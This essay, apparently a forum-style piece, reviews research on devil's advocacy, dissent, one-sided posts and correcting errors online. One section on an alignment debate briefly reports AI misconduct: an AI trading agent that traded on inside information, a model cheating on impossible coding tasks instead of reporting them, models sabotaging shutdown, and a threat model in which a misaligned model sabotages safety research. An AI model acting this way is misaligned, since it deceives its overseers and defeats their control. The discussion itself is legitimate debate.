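A group can also combine sincere dissent with an appointed devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups that had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to keep putting money into a losing option. Perhaps the formal role made it easier to press a disagreement that already existed.

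Much of the later work uses a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling what its members know. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Abbott and Baker. All three know the same three good things about Baker. Abbott has six good points, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each person therefore prefers Baker by three points to two. If they share everything they know, Abbott leads by six to three.

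Groups are bad at combining information that is scattered among their members. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes the original experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when the information was scattered. People often bargain over the preferences they arrived with before they have exchanged what they know. When they do exchange it, they mention facts everyone has more often than facts only one person has, and they favour facts that support their own choice.

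Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but groups split between two wrong options found the right one only 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed on a wrong one. Disagreement seemed to help in a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, where half the groups whose three members all preferred different options got the right answer, while groups that started out agreeing never did. But there were only three options, so one member of each divided group must have favoured the right one from the start.

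Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by adding a fourth option, so that all three members of a group could disagree and all be wrong. They had 135 groups choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members agreed on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better even when nobody had started with the right candidate, and better still when somebody had. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups split three ways. Disagreement helped mostly because groups discussed the candidates more intensively, and partly because their discussions were less biased.

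This is the best experimental support for publishing a view that may well be wrong. The researcher in the planted-fault example who tried a tool on both kinds of fault but never wrote it up has one piece of a hidden profile, and a dissenter can prompt them to share it even if the dissenter is wrong. However, the people in the experiment sincerely held their wrong opinions, and three people who must choose a candidate together can't easily ignore one another.

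### Studies in which appointed critics helped

Management researchers have a much better opinion of devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that using one led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups making business decisions. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which one side proposes a plan and the other answers with a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The rest talked until they reached a consensus. The devil's advocate and dialectical inquiry groups both made better recommendations than the consensus groups, but people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

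Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also found an advantage for the devil's advocate. Groups with one considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups that used dialectical inquiry or expert advice.

In a companion paper, *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995), Valacich and Schwenk came closer than anyone else to testing uncharitable argument. Each participant or group received a recommended decision and a consultant's written critique of it, which was either objective and unemotional or emotional and "carping". People who read the objective version made better decisions. Groups that met face to face and read the carping version considered the fewest alternatives and made the worst decisions. They also needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree,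 so a group that agrees quickly may have stopped thinking about a problem without resolving it.

The damage was clearest in face-to-face groups, so it may be less of a risk for people who argue in writing. But Valacich and Schwenk advise critics to be objective whether or not the group meets in person. An argument can also be uncharitable without carping, as when an author politely attributes to opponents a view they don't hold. Nobody in this experiment had to correct a misstatement of their own position.

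Critical comments can increase how much people write without improving its average quality. Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990) had groups generate ideas by computer while an accomplice typed either supportive or critical remarks. Anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the most comments and the most original solutions, but the average solution was no better. An author who judges by the number of replies would call that a success, and it might be one if the author needs only one good objection and has plenty of time to read.

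The benefit of a devil's advocate may also depend on the audience's cognitive complexity, roughly the number of distinct considerations someone can keep in view and connect. Forum posts reach readers with both high and low complexity. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) sorted people by cognitive complexity and then gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer. Devil's advocate groups whose members scored low on complexity also made worse recommendations than the other groups and took part less equally.

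### Why the results differ

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Management researchers mostly compared groups that had an appointed critic with groups that had none, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with an apparently sincere one. An appointed critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere dissenter.

The critics in the management studies also gave people information, since a consultant's report that questions a plan's assumptions contains objections the group may not have considered. Nemeth, by contrast, kept the words the same, so only the critic's apparent motive could make a difference. An objection that is new to readers may help them whoever makes it, but the author's sincerity probably matters more when they have heard the objection many times.

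The researchers also measured different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, the management researchers judged the quality of recommendations, and the hidden-profile researchers checked whether groups had found the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better ones. They also doubt that we can learn much about dissent from experiments on devil's advocates, because appointing one gives the discussion more structure, and the structure might be what helps.

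If people discount a critic for having been singled out for the role, asking everyone to criticise might avoid the problem. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues gave 52 groups of five women at Berkeley 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion. Groups told to debate and criticise one another's ideas came up with more ideas than groups given no special instructions. Groups told not to criticise, the usual rule in brainstorming, didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers counted ideas but did not test whether any would reduce traffic. Still, telling a whole group that criticism is welcome takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to overstate anything.

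### Whether arguing on demand harms the arguer

These experiments all study the audience, but Yudkowsky worries about the person who argues. The philosopher Michael Ruse had written about defending positions he didn't hold, partly to stimulate debate and partly to see how far a position could be pushed before it collapsed. Yudkowsky objected in his 2008 essay *Against Devil's Advocacy* that this trains people to rationalise. The central passage, quoted in the blog post *Rationalizing Versus Reasoning* (2008), begins: "I discovered that my mind could, if asked, invent arguments for anything."

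Anyone can invent a reason why there might be a chocolate cake in the asteroid belt, to use Yudkowsky's example, but the invented reason is no evidence that the cake exists. In Yudkowsky's view, real thinking can force people to an answer they don't like, while those who practise arguing for any conclusion lose this check and get better at fooling themselves. Yudkowsky declined to argue that human intelligence is close to the theoretical limit, and advised anyone who wanted to hear the case to find someone who believed it, advice Mill would have agreed with.

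Brandon Watson, a philosophy blogger, replied that devil's advocacy is a social process, not a way for individuals to decide what to believe. The advocate raises considerations that the group lacks, and the group weighs them. Watson said everyone knows that the advocate is supposed to offer reasonably plausible arguments, which the cake example is not. Robin Hanson described using this approach in his teaching. He asked students to take and defend policy positions, then defended any major position that nobody had taken.

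Some people deliberately argue one side to draw out other people's reasons. A forum commenter who had been following a murder trial described arguing at length on other forums that a break-in at the scene was not staged, to learn why so many people thought it was. The commenter said this brought out reasons that agreeing would not have, and revealed flaws in the commenter's own understanding of the evidence. The account comes from someone who enjoys arguing, but it describes the method working as intended.

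The reply to Yudkowsky is convincing when everyone knows that the role will end, as it does when a class finishes. It is less convincing when someone defends an overstatement under their own name for weeks, because by then they may want to be right. Yudkowsky and Watson both reasoned from experience, and none of the experiments measured the advocate's own judgement afterwards.

Nemeth approves of one kind of arguing on demand. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After its staff have researched a stock and decided to buy it, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. Yudkowsky would presumably distrust it, but a talent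 for rationalising does the least harm when people argue against a conclusion they already like, as the firm's staff do. People who write one-sided posts usually argue for a conclusion they lean towards.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model avoids some of the problems of appointing a person. It can generate objections for as long as anyone wants them, and no colleague has to become unpopular. Chiang, Lu and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2024, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They added an AI devil's advocate to groups that were making risk predictions with advice from another AI system. They found some promise in an advocate that argued against the system's advice, because it could help groups judge when to rely on that advice.

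A model can't dissent sincerely, though. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether it could protect a sincere dissenter. They divided 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave them instructions that led the junior to prefer a riskier option. The seniors also decided whether the junior got a bonus, so the junior could lose it by disagreeing with them. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own objections to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own.

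Juniors were happier with the process and the outcome when the AI posted only its own objections. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier study of a similar system, a junior explained, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." When the AI relayed juniors' own views, they felt less safe speaking up, averaging 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without AI. They had expected their opinions to carry more weight coming from the AI, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

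These seniors discounted a real objection because it seemed to come from a machine, much as Nemeth's participants discounted a sincere opinion if an experimenter had asked the person to voice it. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the numbers are rough. The system ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. A current model might argue better, but that might not have changed the seniors' reaction, because they were objecting to the speaker. Across the whole experiment, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

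Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got more encouraging results from a hidden-profile task. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, and gave each member information that pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know which candidate was right. Of the groups with GPT-5, 56.5% chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it.

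Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three kinds of message separately, so the improvement can't be credited to devil's advocacy alone. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting people who had found the answer to vote together. The members already disagreed when they arrived, so the AI added to a real difference of opinion, as in the 2009 experiment on losing investments, rather than replacing one.

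The AI's messages seemed to bring out facts that only one member of the group knew. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of these facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it. When it wrote to each person privately, the increase was not statistically significant, though those groups chose the right candidate just as often. A public objection may be better at getting people to share what they know, which is some reason to post one where everybody can see it.

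Other groups gained less from AI messages. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly improve a main measure of how the groups did. Dividing money among charities has no correct answer that a hidden fact could reveal. Many disagreements about research priorities are more like this than like choosing the candidate with the most good qualities.

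### From small groups to forums

Most of these experiments required a few people to produce an answer together in a couple of hours at most, whereas readers of a forum post can leave whenever they like. *Group strategic decision making* (1995) comes closest to a forum in one respect, because its participants worked together online without having to be there at the same time. Groups that used dialectical inquiry felt they had examined the problem more deeply than groups that aimed for consensus, but their decisions were no better. They also took much longer, accepted the result less readily and were less willing to work together again. A forum that relies on volunteers would struggle if it lost many of them this way.

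Evidence from real organisations is no clearer. According to *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a review that combines data from 78 articles, four decades of research on disagreement about company strategy had not produced consistent findings.

None of these researchers followed an open forum of experts over several months. They didn't measure whether a one-sided post draws out objections that a specific, careful one would not, how long people spend writing corrections, or how many readers remember the original claim and never see the correction. They also couldn't see how such a post affects its author's reputation. An accomplice in an experiment leaves when the session ends, but someone who overstates a claim on a forum will meet many of the same readers again. If those readers decide that the author argues to provoke a reaction, they may discount the next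 post too, even if the author believes it.

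## Writing and labelling a one-sided post

Authors who worry about their reputations can say at the top of a post that it gives only one side. But the note won't make a vague claim answerable, so an author has several decisions to make before writing the post.

### The author's steps

The first step in writing a one-sided post is to pick one claim. If a post makes ten, readers will answer whichever is easiest to attack, which may not be the one the author wants tested.

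The author should then word the claim so that a particular fact would count against it. Stating confidence as a percentage also helps, because "fairly sure" can mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another.

Next the author says what the post leaves out. It is better to name the best opposing argument than to write "this is one-sided", which gives readers little to go on. Opponents should appear in their own words, or in paraphrases that the author marks as paraphrases. Finally, the author asks for a particular kind of reply from the people who could give it. For the invented example about auditing tools, the note might read:

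> I think there's a 70% chance that the tools that rank highest on planted faults won't rank highest on accidental ones. I argue only for that claim here. The best argument I've left out is that planted faults at least weed out bad tools. Where I describe the tests' defenders without quoting them, the words are mine, and I haven't shown them this post. I'd most like to hear from anyone who has run the same tool on both kinds of fault.

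Nemeth's experiments suggest that people engage less with a critic who is playing a role. This author isn't playing a role, since the 70% is sincere and the author admits in the note to selecting arguments. None of those experiments tested that kind of admission.

### Three labels in use

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner began a series of short posts on LessWrong, introduced as a writing exercise. Steiner planned to post one "hot take" a day for 25 days or until the takes ran out. The list in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* stops at 14 and includes titles such as "We're not going to reverse-engineer the AI".

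From the label, readers can expect something quick and opinionated, but they can't tell which takes Steiner would defend. The title of his eighth take is much more one-sided than the post. In the title, he urges people to blur the distinction between outer alignment (the training process aims at what humans want) and inner alignment (the resulting AI aims at what the training process aims at). He starts the post by denying that people should never say "inner alignment", and calls the distinction outstandingly useful for some kinds of AI development.

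The 14 posts drew 81 comments, 47 of them on three posts. Readers' votes were a poor guide to which posts started a discussion. The post with the highest score got four comments. The post with the most comments, 22, was a request to talk less about "the human's utility function", meaning a single measure of everything a person wants.

Kaarel Hänni's *An Advent of Thought* (2025) also began as an Advent project, with 24 claims about thinking and alignment planned for December 2024. Hänni posted the first eight in March 2025, under titles such as "alignment is infinite". In the introduction, Hänni assigns each claim a probability of typically at least 85% and adds that to a significant extent they stand or fall together. If each of the eight claims were 85% likely, the chance that all eight were true would be 27% if they were independent, but 85% if they had to be either all true or all false.

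A footnote describes how a one-sided argument can start without anyone planning it. If you half agree with X and everyone in the room says X, you may argue for not-X and exaggerate, even though you would argue for X in a room full of people who reject it. Hänni wrote early drafts this way, decided that it was "annoying/bad", and rewrote most of them. He kept the titles hyperbolic so that they would be crisp, and gave his real position in the text below them. He also asked readers to reason him out of his claims, but warned that he might not answer those who tried.

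The third author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had worked on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research. In his November 2025 post, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that AI models increasingly do what their developers intend, and that present methods will probably be enough to keep it that way. In an opening note, he says he is fairly but not fully convinced, hopes for a vigorous and civilised debate, and invites readers "to attack my weak points". He does not say there which objections would change his mind, and the post covers honesty, hacking, bioterrorism, computer security and the ethics of insider trading.

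### What the invitation brought back

Many readers accepted it. The post claimed, among other things, that it is really difficult to make AI models dishonest just by prompting them. A commenter replied that models lied to them every day, and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had apparently invented quotations from a PDF. Garriga-Alonso tried the same PDF and got genuine quotations, but the model had found them elsewhere and hadn't disclosed that it couldn't read the file. Much of the long exchange that followed was about whether to call this lying or hallucination, so some of the disagreement was about a word, as it was with CaML's question about "neglected" suffering.

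A shorter comment was more useful because it gave specific evidence about whether clear instructions are enough to prevent misbehaviour. Garriga-Alonso had discussed an experiment in which an AI trading agent, under pressure from colleagues, traded on inside information. He thought the agent had guessed that its bosses wanted this, and pointed out that clear instructions against it almost eliminated the behaviour. The commenter cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even though researchers had told it to report the problem instead.

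Garriga-Alonso conceded that he had forgotten about thieves stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. After looking up experiments on whether models resist shutdown, he agreed that one model's sabotage was real resistance. When commenters varied the wording of an image-generation test, he lost most of his confidence that it showed models' feelings about their training. One critic, who expected smarter models to seek power, also moved toward his view, telling him "Your point is growing on me".

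In the most revealing reply, a commenter misread Garriga-Alonso's argument as the claim that future models won't seek power because current ones don't. Garriga-Alonso answered that he was arguing by induction. Each model is only a little smarter than the last, so an aligned model can help to align its successor, which can help to align the next. He added that even this was too simple, because the process might be unstable. The commenter was surprised that so much depended on an idea the post had barely mentioned. If Garriga-Alonso had opened with it, people could have challenged it from the start.

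Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, responded with a post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He was quite positive about the alignment of current models but very worried about future ones. In the comments, he agreed that having each model help align the next was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But he thought the gap between successive models was growing, which would make each handover harder, and that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself. Another commenter objected that whether the gap grows or stays constant depends on how you measure it. This disagreement comes close to a crux, and although it emerged under a post that had acknowledged both sides, the one-sided post deserves some credit for provoking it.

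Simon Lermen, another AI safety researcher, commented that AI will at some point go from being unable to take over to being able to, and that safeguards will then have to work the first time. Lermen argued that tests on current models can't settle whether the safeguards will work, because a takeover isn't yet a realistic option for a model. The comment led to a recorded debate, in which Garriga-Alonso argued that models like Claude Opus 3 are good "to their core" and can help align the next generation. Lermen argued that present methods are too weak to scale and that we may get only one attempt. The summary published with the recording includes no concession by either of them. One listener still mostly disagreed with Garriga-Alonso afterwards, but gave his view a probability of over 20%, and a slightly weaker version of it over 40%.

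None of this changed his main conclusion. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The discussion was somewhat useful to readers because it corrected his details and brought out his real argument, but it would have disappointed an author hoping to learn whether the headline claim was true.

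### Publishing what you don't fully believe

Hänni and Garriga-Alonso mostly believed what they wrote. Authors who don't can find some support from the philosophers Dang and Bright, who imagine a scientist called Zahra. She reaches a new hypothesis by sound methods and argues for it in a leading journal, although she knows that existing research is on balance against it and doesn't fully believe it herself. Later work proves it false. Dang and Bright think Zahra behaved exactly as a scientist should. They argue that new findings in active fields often turn out to be wrong, so scientists who know this have reason to doubt their own. A rule that authors must believe their conclusions would therefore favour people who don't know this or think they are exceptions.

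They suggest instead that authors should publish a conclusion only if their own properly conducted study, plus whatever earlier work their field expects them to check, would justify believing it. This rule is stricter than it sounds. Suppose someone ran an auditing tool on both kinds of fault and found no difference. They would probably break the rule if they left that result out of a post calling planted-fault tests worthless.

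In 2019 Plakias argued similarly that, in philosophy, requiring authors to believe what they publish would penalise people who treat disagreement as a reason for doubt, and favour the arrogant. Plakias rejects the usual answer, that doubtful authors can hedge, because hedged claims get less attention and because some authors doubt themselves more than they doubt their evidence, so they can't trust their own judgement of how much to hedge. In one example, an imaginary philosopher called Rayna publishes a thesis chapter because her adviser suggests it, then defends it against critics with little confidence, although it is correct. People who deliberately overstate their views on forums rarely have this kind of self-doubt.

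The philosopher Will Fleisher would let authors disbelieve claims they make to start a debate, but not claims readers will take on trust. Plakias objects that an expert may read a sentence as an invitation to argue while a novice reads the same sentence as plain fact, and concludes that authors should be free to disbelieve both kinds of claim. On a forum full of newcomers, the objection could just as well support a stricter rule.

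Sarıhan (2022) gives the strongest reply to Plakias in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*. Authors who don't believe a claim usually have a reason, and if it bears on whether the claim is true, omitting it withholds evidence from readers. Plakias answers that an author's belief isn't good evidence for a claim, which is why journals can have papers reviewed without revealing who wrote them. Plakias is right about the belief, but Sarıhan is asking for the reason behind the doubt, which anonymous reviewers can't see either. Someone writing a one-sided post can easily meet the objection by stating their main doubt in a sentence.

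In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu worries about what happens when many authors overstate their work. Basu cites a study of biomedical abstracts in which positive words such as "novel" and "groundbreaking" became 880% more common between 1974 and 2015. The study's researchers suspected that scientists now think they must exaggerate to get published. If everyone exaggerates, doing so stops attracting extra attention, and careful papers look weak by comparison. Basu thinks research communities do better when authors believe, or are at least committed to, what they argue.

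### One author writing both sides

An author could avoid leaving anything out by arguing both sides. In 2023 Davis published a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir about what the success of language models implies for alignment. LessWrong's editors featured the post. The person who announced this thought both characters were partly straw men but still found the contrast between them helpful.

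Another reader thought Davis would fail an ideological Turing test for one side. To pass this test, a writer has to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it take the writer for one of them. The reader's only evidence was that Doomimir had cited the claim that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, meaning that its skills carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. The reader offered to bet that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had also written imagined dialogues, would say they wouldn't use that phrase in this context. Davis agreed that Doomimir was making a different, though still legitimate, point and deleted the phrase.

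A reader of *The Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue with the same characters, started to object to it and then wondered whether the problem mattered, since Davis wasn't presenting it as the definitive debate. Calling a dialogue fictional lowers expectations, but readers will still take Doomimir's lines as what pessimists think, and the label doesn't show which lines are wrong. Davis could fix one wrong line only because someone who knew the pessimists' view pointed it out. A pessimist reading the draft might have caught it sooner.

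### When the label gets left behind

Garriga-Alonso's post had a footnote arguing that insider trading isn't immoral. A commenter replied that if it were allowed, someone important in a company could bet against its shares and then ruin it. Garriga-Alonso retracted most of the footnote and added a note to the LessWrong version calling it naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". The copy on his own blog still has the original footnote, so readers who don't follow the link at the top to the LessWrong discussion won't learn that he changed his mind.

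Labels get lost in the same way. Hänni's 85% and the warning about hyperbolic titles are in the introduction, but many of the notes can be read alone, so someone who follows a link to "alignment is infinite" may see neither. An author can reduce this risk by putting the doubt in the claim itself. People can easily quote "planted-fault tests tell us nothing" without the note above it, but if a sentence begins "I think it 70% likely", they would have to cut those words to remove the doubt.

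## What correction costs and who pays it

Even a well-labelled one-sided post depends on other people taking the trouble to correct it. Cunningham's Law is the joke that people will correct a wrong answer faster than they will answer a question. Steven McGeady, a former Intel executive, put the law in writing in 2010, in a comment on a *New York Times* language blog. He named it after Ward Cunningham, the inventor of the wiki and a former colleague at the electronics company Tektronix. McGeady remembered Cunningham giving him this advice about the discussion network Usenet in the early 1980s. Cunningham denies having given it, and has called the law "a misquote that disproves itself by propagating through the internet".

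Cunningham did correct the misquotation, as the law predicts, but people went on repeating it. A provocation can therefore draw informed replies without those replies reaching the people who read the original. This may matter less to an author who mainly wants the replies, but everyone else depends on seeing them.

### Whether a wrong answer draws better replies

The journalist Kevin Donnellan tested the law for a week and wrote about it in The Outline's *I spent a week being wrong online*. Using new accounts under three invented names, he put American national parks in the wrong states and wrote that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was stabbed to death, when he was shot. Almost nobody responded on Twitter, where the accounts had no followers. People on Reddit and Facebook corrected him, mostly kindly, and often added useful advice. Some were so keen to discuss what would have happened if Ferdinand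 had lived that they missed the mistake. When Donnellan told an astronomy group with 240,000 members that a volcano on Venus was on Mercury, the post got likes and a compliment, and two people pointed out the error only hours later.

Donnellan decided that the law was "a bit of a stretch", because he thought the groups that corrected him would also have answered an ordinary question. He didn't test this by asking ordinary questions, and he often put his mistakes inside questions, so his week can't show whether posting a mistake works better than just asking. His results seemed to depend more on where he posted than on how wrong he was.

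No controlled experiment seems to have compared posting wrong answers with asking questions. The closest is *Good Question!*, in which Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave anonymous upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In their sample of 22,856, the extra visibility from an upvote made an answer more likely. The researchers didn't add mistakes to the questions, so the experiment shows that attention draws answers but doesn't test whether errors do.

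People may even be more willing to agree than to correct. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) reports that people were more likely to endorse a claim they thought true than to dispute one they thought false. Those who disputed a claim were more confident in their judgement and were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for those who endorsed one. Objections to a provocation may therefore be better informed than agreement with it, but about a fifth of the disputes in the study were mistaken.

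In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand tested whether hedging a correction affects how people respond to it. They sent corrections to 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. The corrections were either direct or hedged, and their explanations were either simple or detailed. Neither difference had much effect on how likely people were to reply or to accept the correction. The experiment didn't test hedging in original claims, but if it has as little effect in forum posts, an author gains few replies by removing the hedges.

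People do correct mistakes about things they know first-hand. *SEAM* (2026) describes a shared memory system that responded to a community's posts by recalling related ones. Without being asked, 21 people wrote 155 follow-ups, about a quarter of which corrected the system or added to the original post. One person pointed out that the system had recorded a pet rat as a cat. The study was small and observational, but it suggests that colleagues are likely to correct someone who misdescribes their views.

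### Whether readers see the corrections and believe them

A good reply can teach the author something even if nobody else reads it. Other readers benefit only if the author changes the post or they read the reply and accept it.

Authors often don't return to a thread after someone challenges their claims. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares Reddit with Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. On Reddit, authors returned after 41% of challenges, and 13% of challenges led to some sign that anyone was repairing the original claim. Both figures were close to zero on Moltbook.

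McGeady thought Wikipedia was perhaps the best-known proof of Cunningham's Law, but mistakes can last a long time there too. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) looks at how long articles keep citing papers after journals retract them. It suggests that editors are willing to fix these citations but may not notice them. Over time, editors also seemed increasingly likely to deal with papers that had more obvious faults. A crude overstatement may therefore be easier to correct than a subtle one, though it can still go uncorrected for a long time.

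Seeing a correction doesn't always change people's minds. Altay, Andı and colleagues (*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, 2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. A third saw the posts alone. The rest also saw short comments from other users debunking four of the false posts, and for half of this group the comments linked to a news organisation's fact check.

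The comments lowered belief in the false posts and willingness to share them by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. The effect was statistically significant only in India, and only for comments with links. British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so there was little to correct. Altay and colleagues showed participants the comments directly, so the effect would presumably be smaller on a real site, where many readers never reach the comments.

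Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, found a clearer benefit. They showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a meme claiming that pasteurising milk destroys its nutrients. Some people saw only the meme, while others also saw two replies that corrected it and linked to US health agencies. The replies were neutral, sympathetic or rude ("even idiots like you"), and all three reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount. The rude replies also made the original post seem less civil. Together with Martel and colleagues' finding that detail made little difference, this suggests that people can save time by writing short corrections without worrying much about tone.

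Replies can also mislead. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom with more than 170,000 observations. Corrections made false news less believable, but mistaken corrections could do the same to true news. People seemed to go by whatever they had read last instead of weighing the arguments, so a bad objection at the end of a thread could undo the effect of a good one further up.

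Being corrected may even make people behave worse. *Correcting Online Falsehoods Can Make Matters Worse* (Dizikes, 2021) describes a field experiment by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Bots that looked like ordinary users replied politely with a link to a fact check. Over the next 24 hours, the accuracy of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%, and the language of their retweets became about 3% more toxic. Their original tweets got no worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that public correction shifted people's attention from accuracy to something like embarrassment. Authors who have asked for objections may take them better than people corrected by a stranger.

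All of these experiments tested how the general public responds to corrections of misinformation. Researchers reading about their own field may follow a thread for longer and judge the arguments better, but they may also have published work to defend. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on researchers.

### Adding up the hours

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The factor of ten in Brandolini's law isn't a measurement, and the ratio depends on the claim. One good counterexample is enough to refute "planted-fault tests tell us nothing", but someone answering a vague post first has to work out what it means.

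One way to judge a provocation is to compare it with showing people the draft. Publishing without asking anyone saves time for the author and for the people who would have read the draft. Afterwards, people spend time writing corrections and reading them, and readers who miss the corrections may waste time because of the mistake. The provocation is the better choice if

V > W + R + M − S

where V is the value of any disagreement it brings out that showing people the draft would have missed, W is the time spent writing corrections, R is the time spent reading them, M is the time that misled readers waste, and S is the time saved by not consulting anyone. Everything is in hours.

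The following numbers are invented. An author saves six hours by not consulting eight people, who would each have spent 15 minutes on the draft, so S is 8. After publication, five of the eight notice the same mistake and spend two hours each correcting it, so W is 10. The post has 1,000 readers. Of these, 300 see the corrections and spend two minutes each on them, so R is also 10. The other 700 never see them, and one in a hundred of those wastes five hours because of the mistake, so M is 35. The disagreement has to be worth more than

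10 + 10 + 35 − 8 = 47 hours

which is a little over a working week. The author, meanwhile, is six hours better off. Someone who counts only their own time will think the post worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it.

A post can be worth the 47 hours spent on it if, for example, it prompts the researcher who tried an auditing tool on both planted and accidental faults to publish the results, and this saves another team two weeks of repeating the work. But the author can't know in advance that this will happen. If only one such post in ten draws a reply like that, the reply has to be worth 470 hours, or almost 12 working weeks, to make up for all ten. Only replies from people the author wouldn't have thought to ask count towards this, because the author could have had the five corrections by showing people the draft.

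Several changes would lower the bar:

| Change | Hours the disagreement has to be worth |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Each correction takes one hour to write instead of two | 42 |
| One person writes a correction and the other four upvote it | 31 |
| The author spends an hour putting a correction at the top, and only 200 readers miss it | 23 |
| The author shows the draft to two of the eight people first | About 0 |

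The third row assumes that reading one correction takes a fifth as long as reading five. The fourth assumes that 800 people each spend 45 seconds reading the note at the top.

Showing the draft to two people helps so much because five of the eight would have spotted the mistake. If the author picks two at random, the chance that neither would spot it is 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%. Asking them takes two hours, including the author's time. If both miss the mistake, corrections and misled readers still use up 55 hours, which at an 11% chance adds about six hours on average. The total is about eight hours, the same as consulting all eight people would have taken, so the post breaks even although it brings out nothing new. The post can also stay as one-sided as the author likes, provided the author fixes what the two readers find.

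The least certain number is the share of readers who waste time because of the mistake. If it is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the disagreement has to be worth only 15.5 hours. Avoiding duplicate corrections then helps more than a note at the top, but showing the draft to two people still helps most. The example also assumes that everyone who sees the corrections believes them. If corrections reduced mistaken belief by only a tenth, which is about the best that Altay and colleagues found, the disagreement would have to be worth about 60 hours instead of 47.

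The few people who know enough to correct a technical post often have the least time to spare, so their hours are worth more. But a good correction may also help people who never read the post, so the two hours it took aren't entirely lost. Forums can shift some of the burden by moderating and limiting submissions, and funders can pay people to find faults, but an author can show someone a draft without waiting for either.

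### When dissent does more harm than good

In the example, people correct one post once. Correction takes more work when researchers have to answer the same objection again and again. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes how two critics, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked a graph that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998, which showed a sharp recent rise in northern hemisphere temperatures. The critics first used an incorrect version of the data, then an analysis that threw out a real warming pattern as noise.

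The *Wall Street Journal* publicised both criticisms, although climate scientists soon answered them. A congressman then demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history, and later called hearings. Mann described responding to the demands as "a major time sink".

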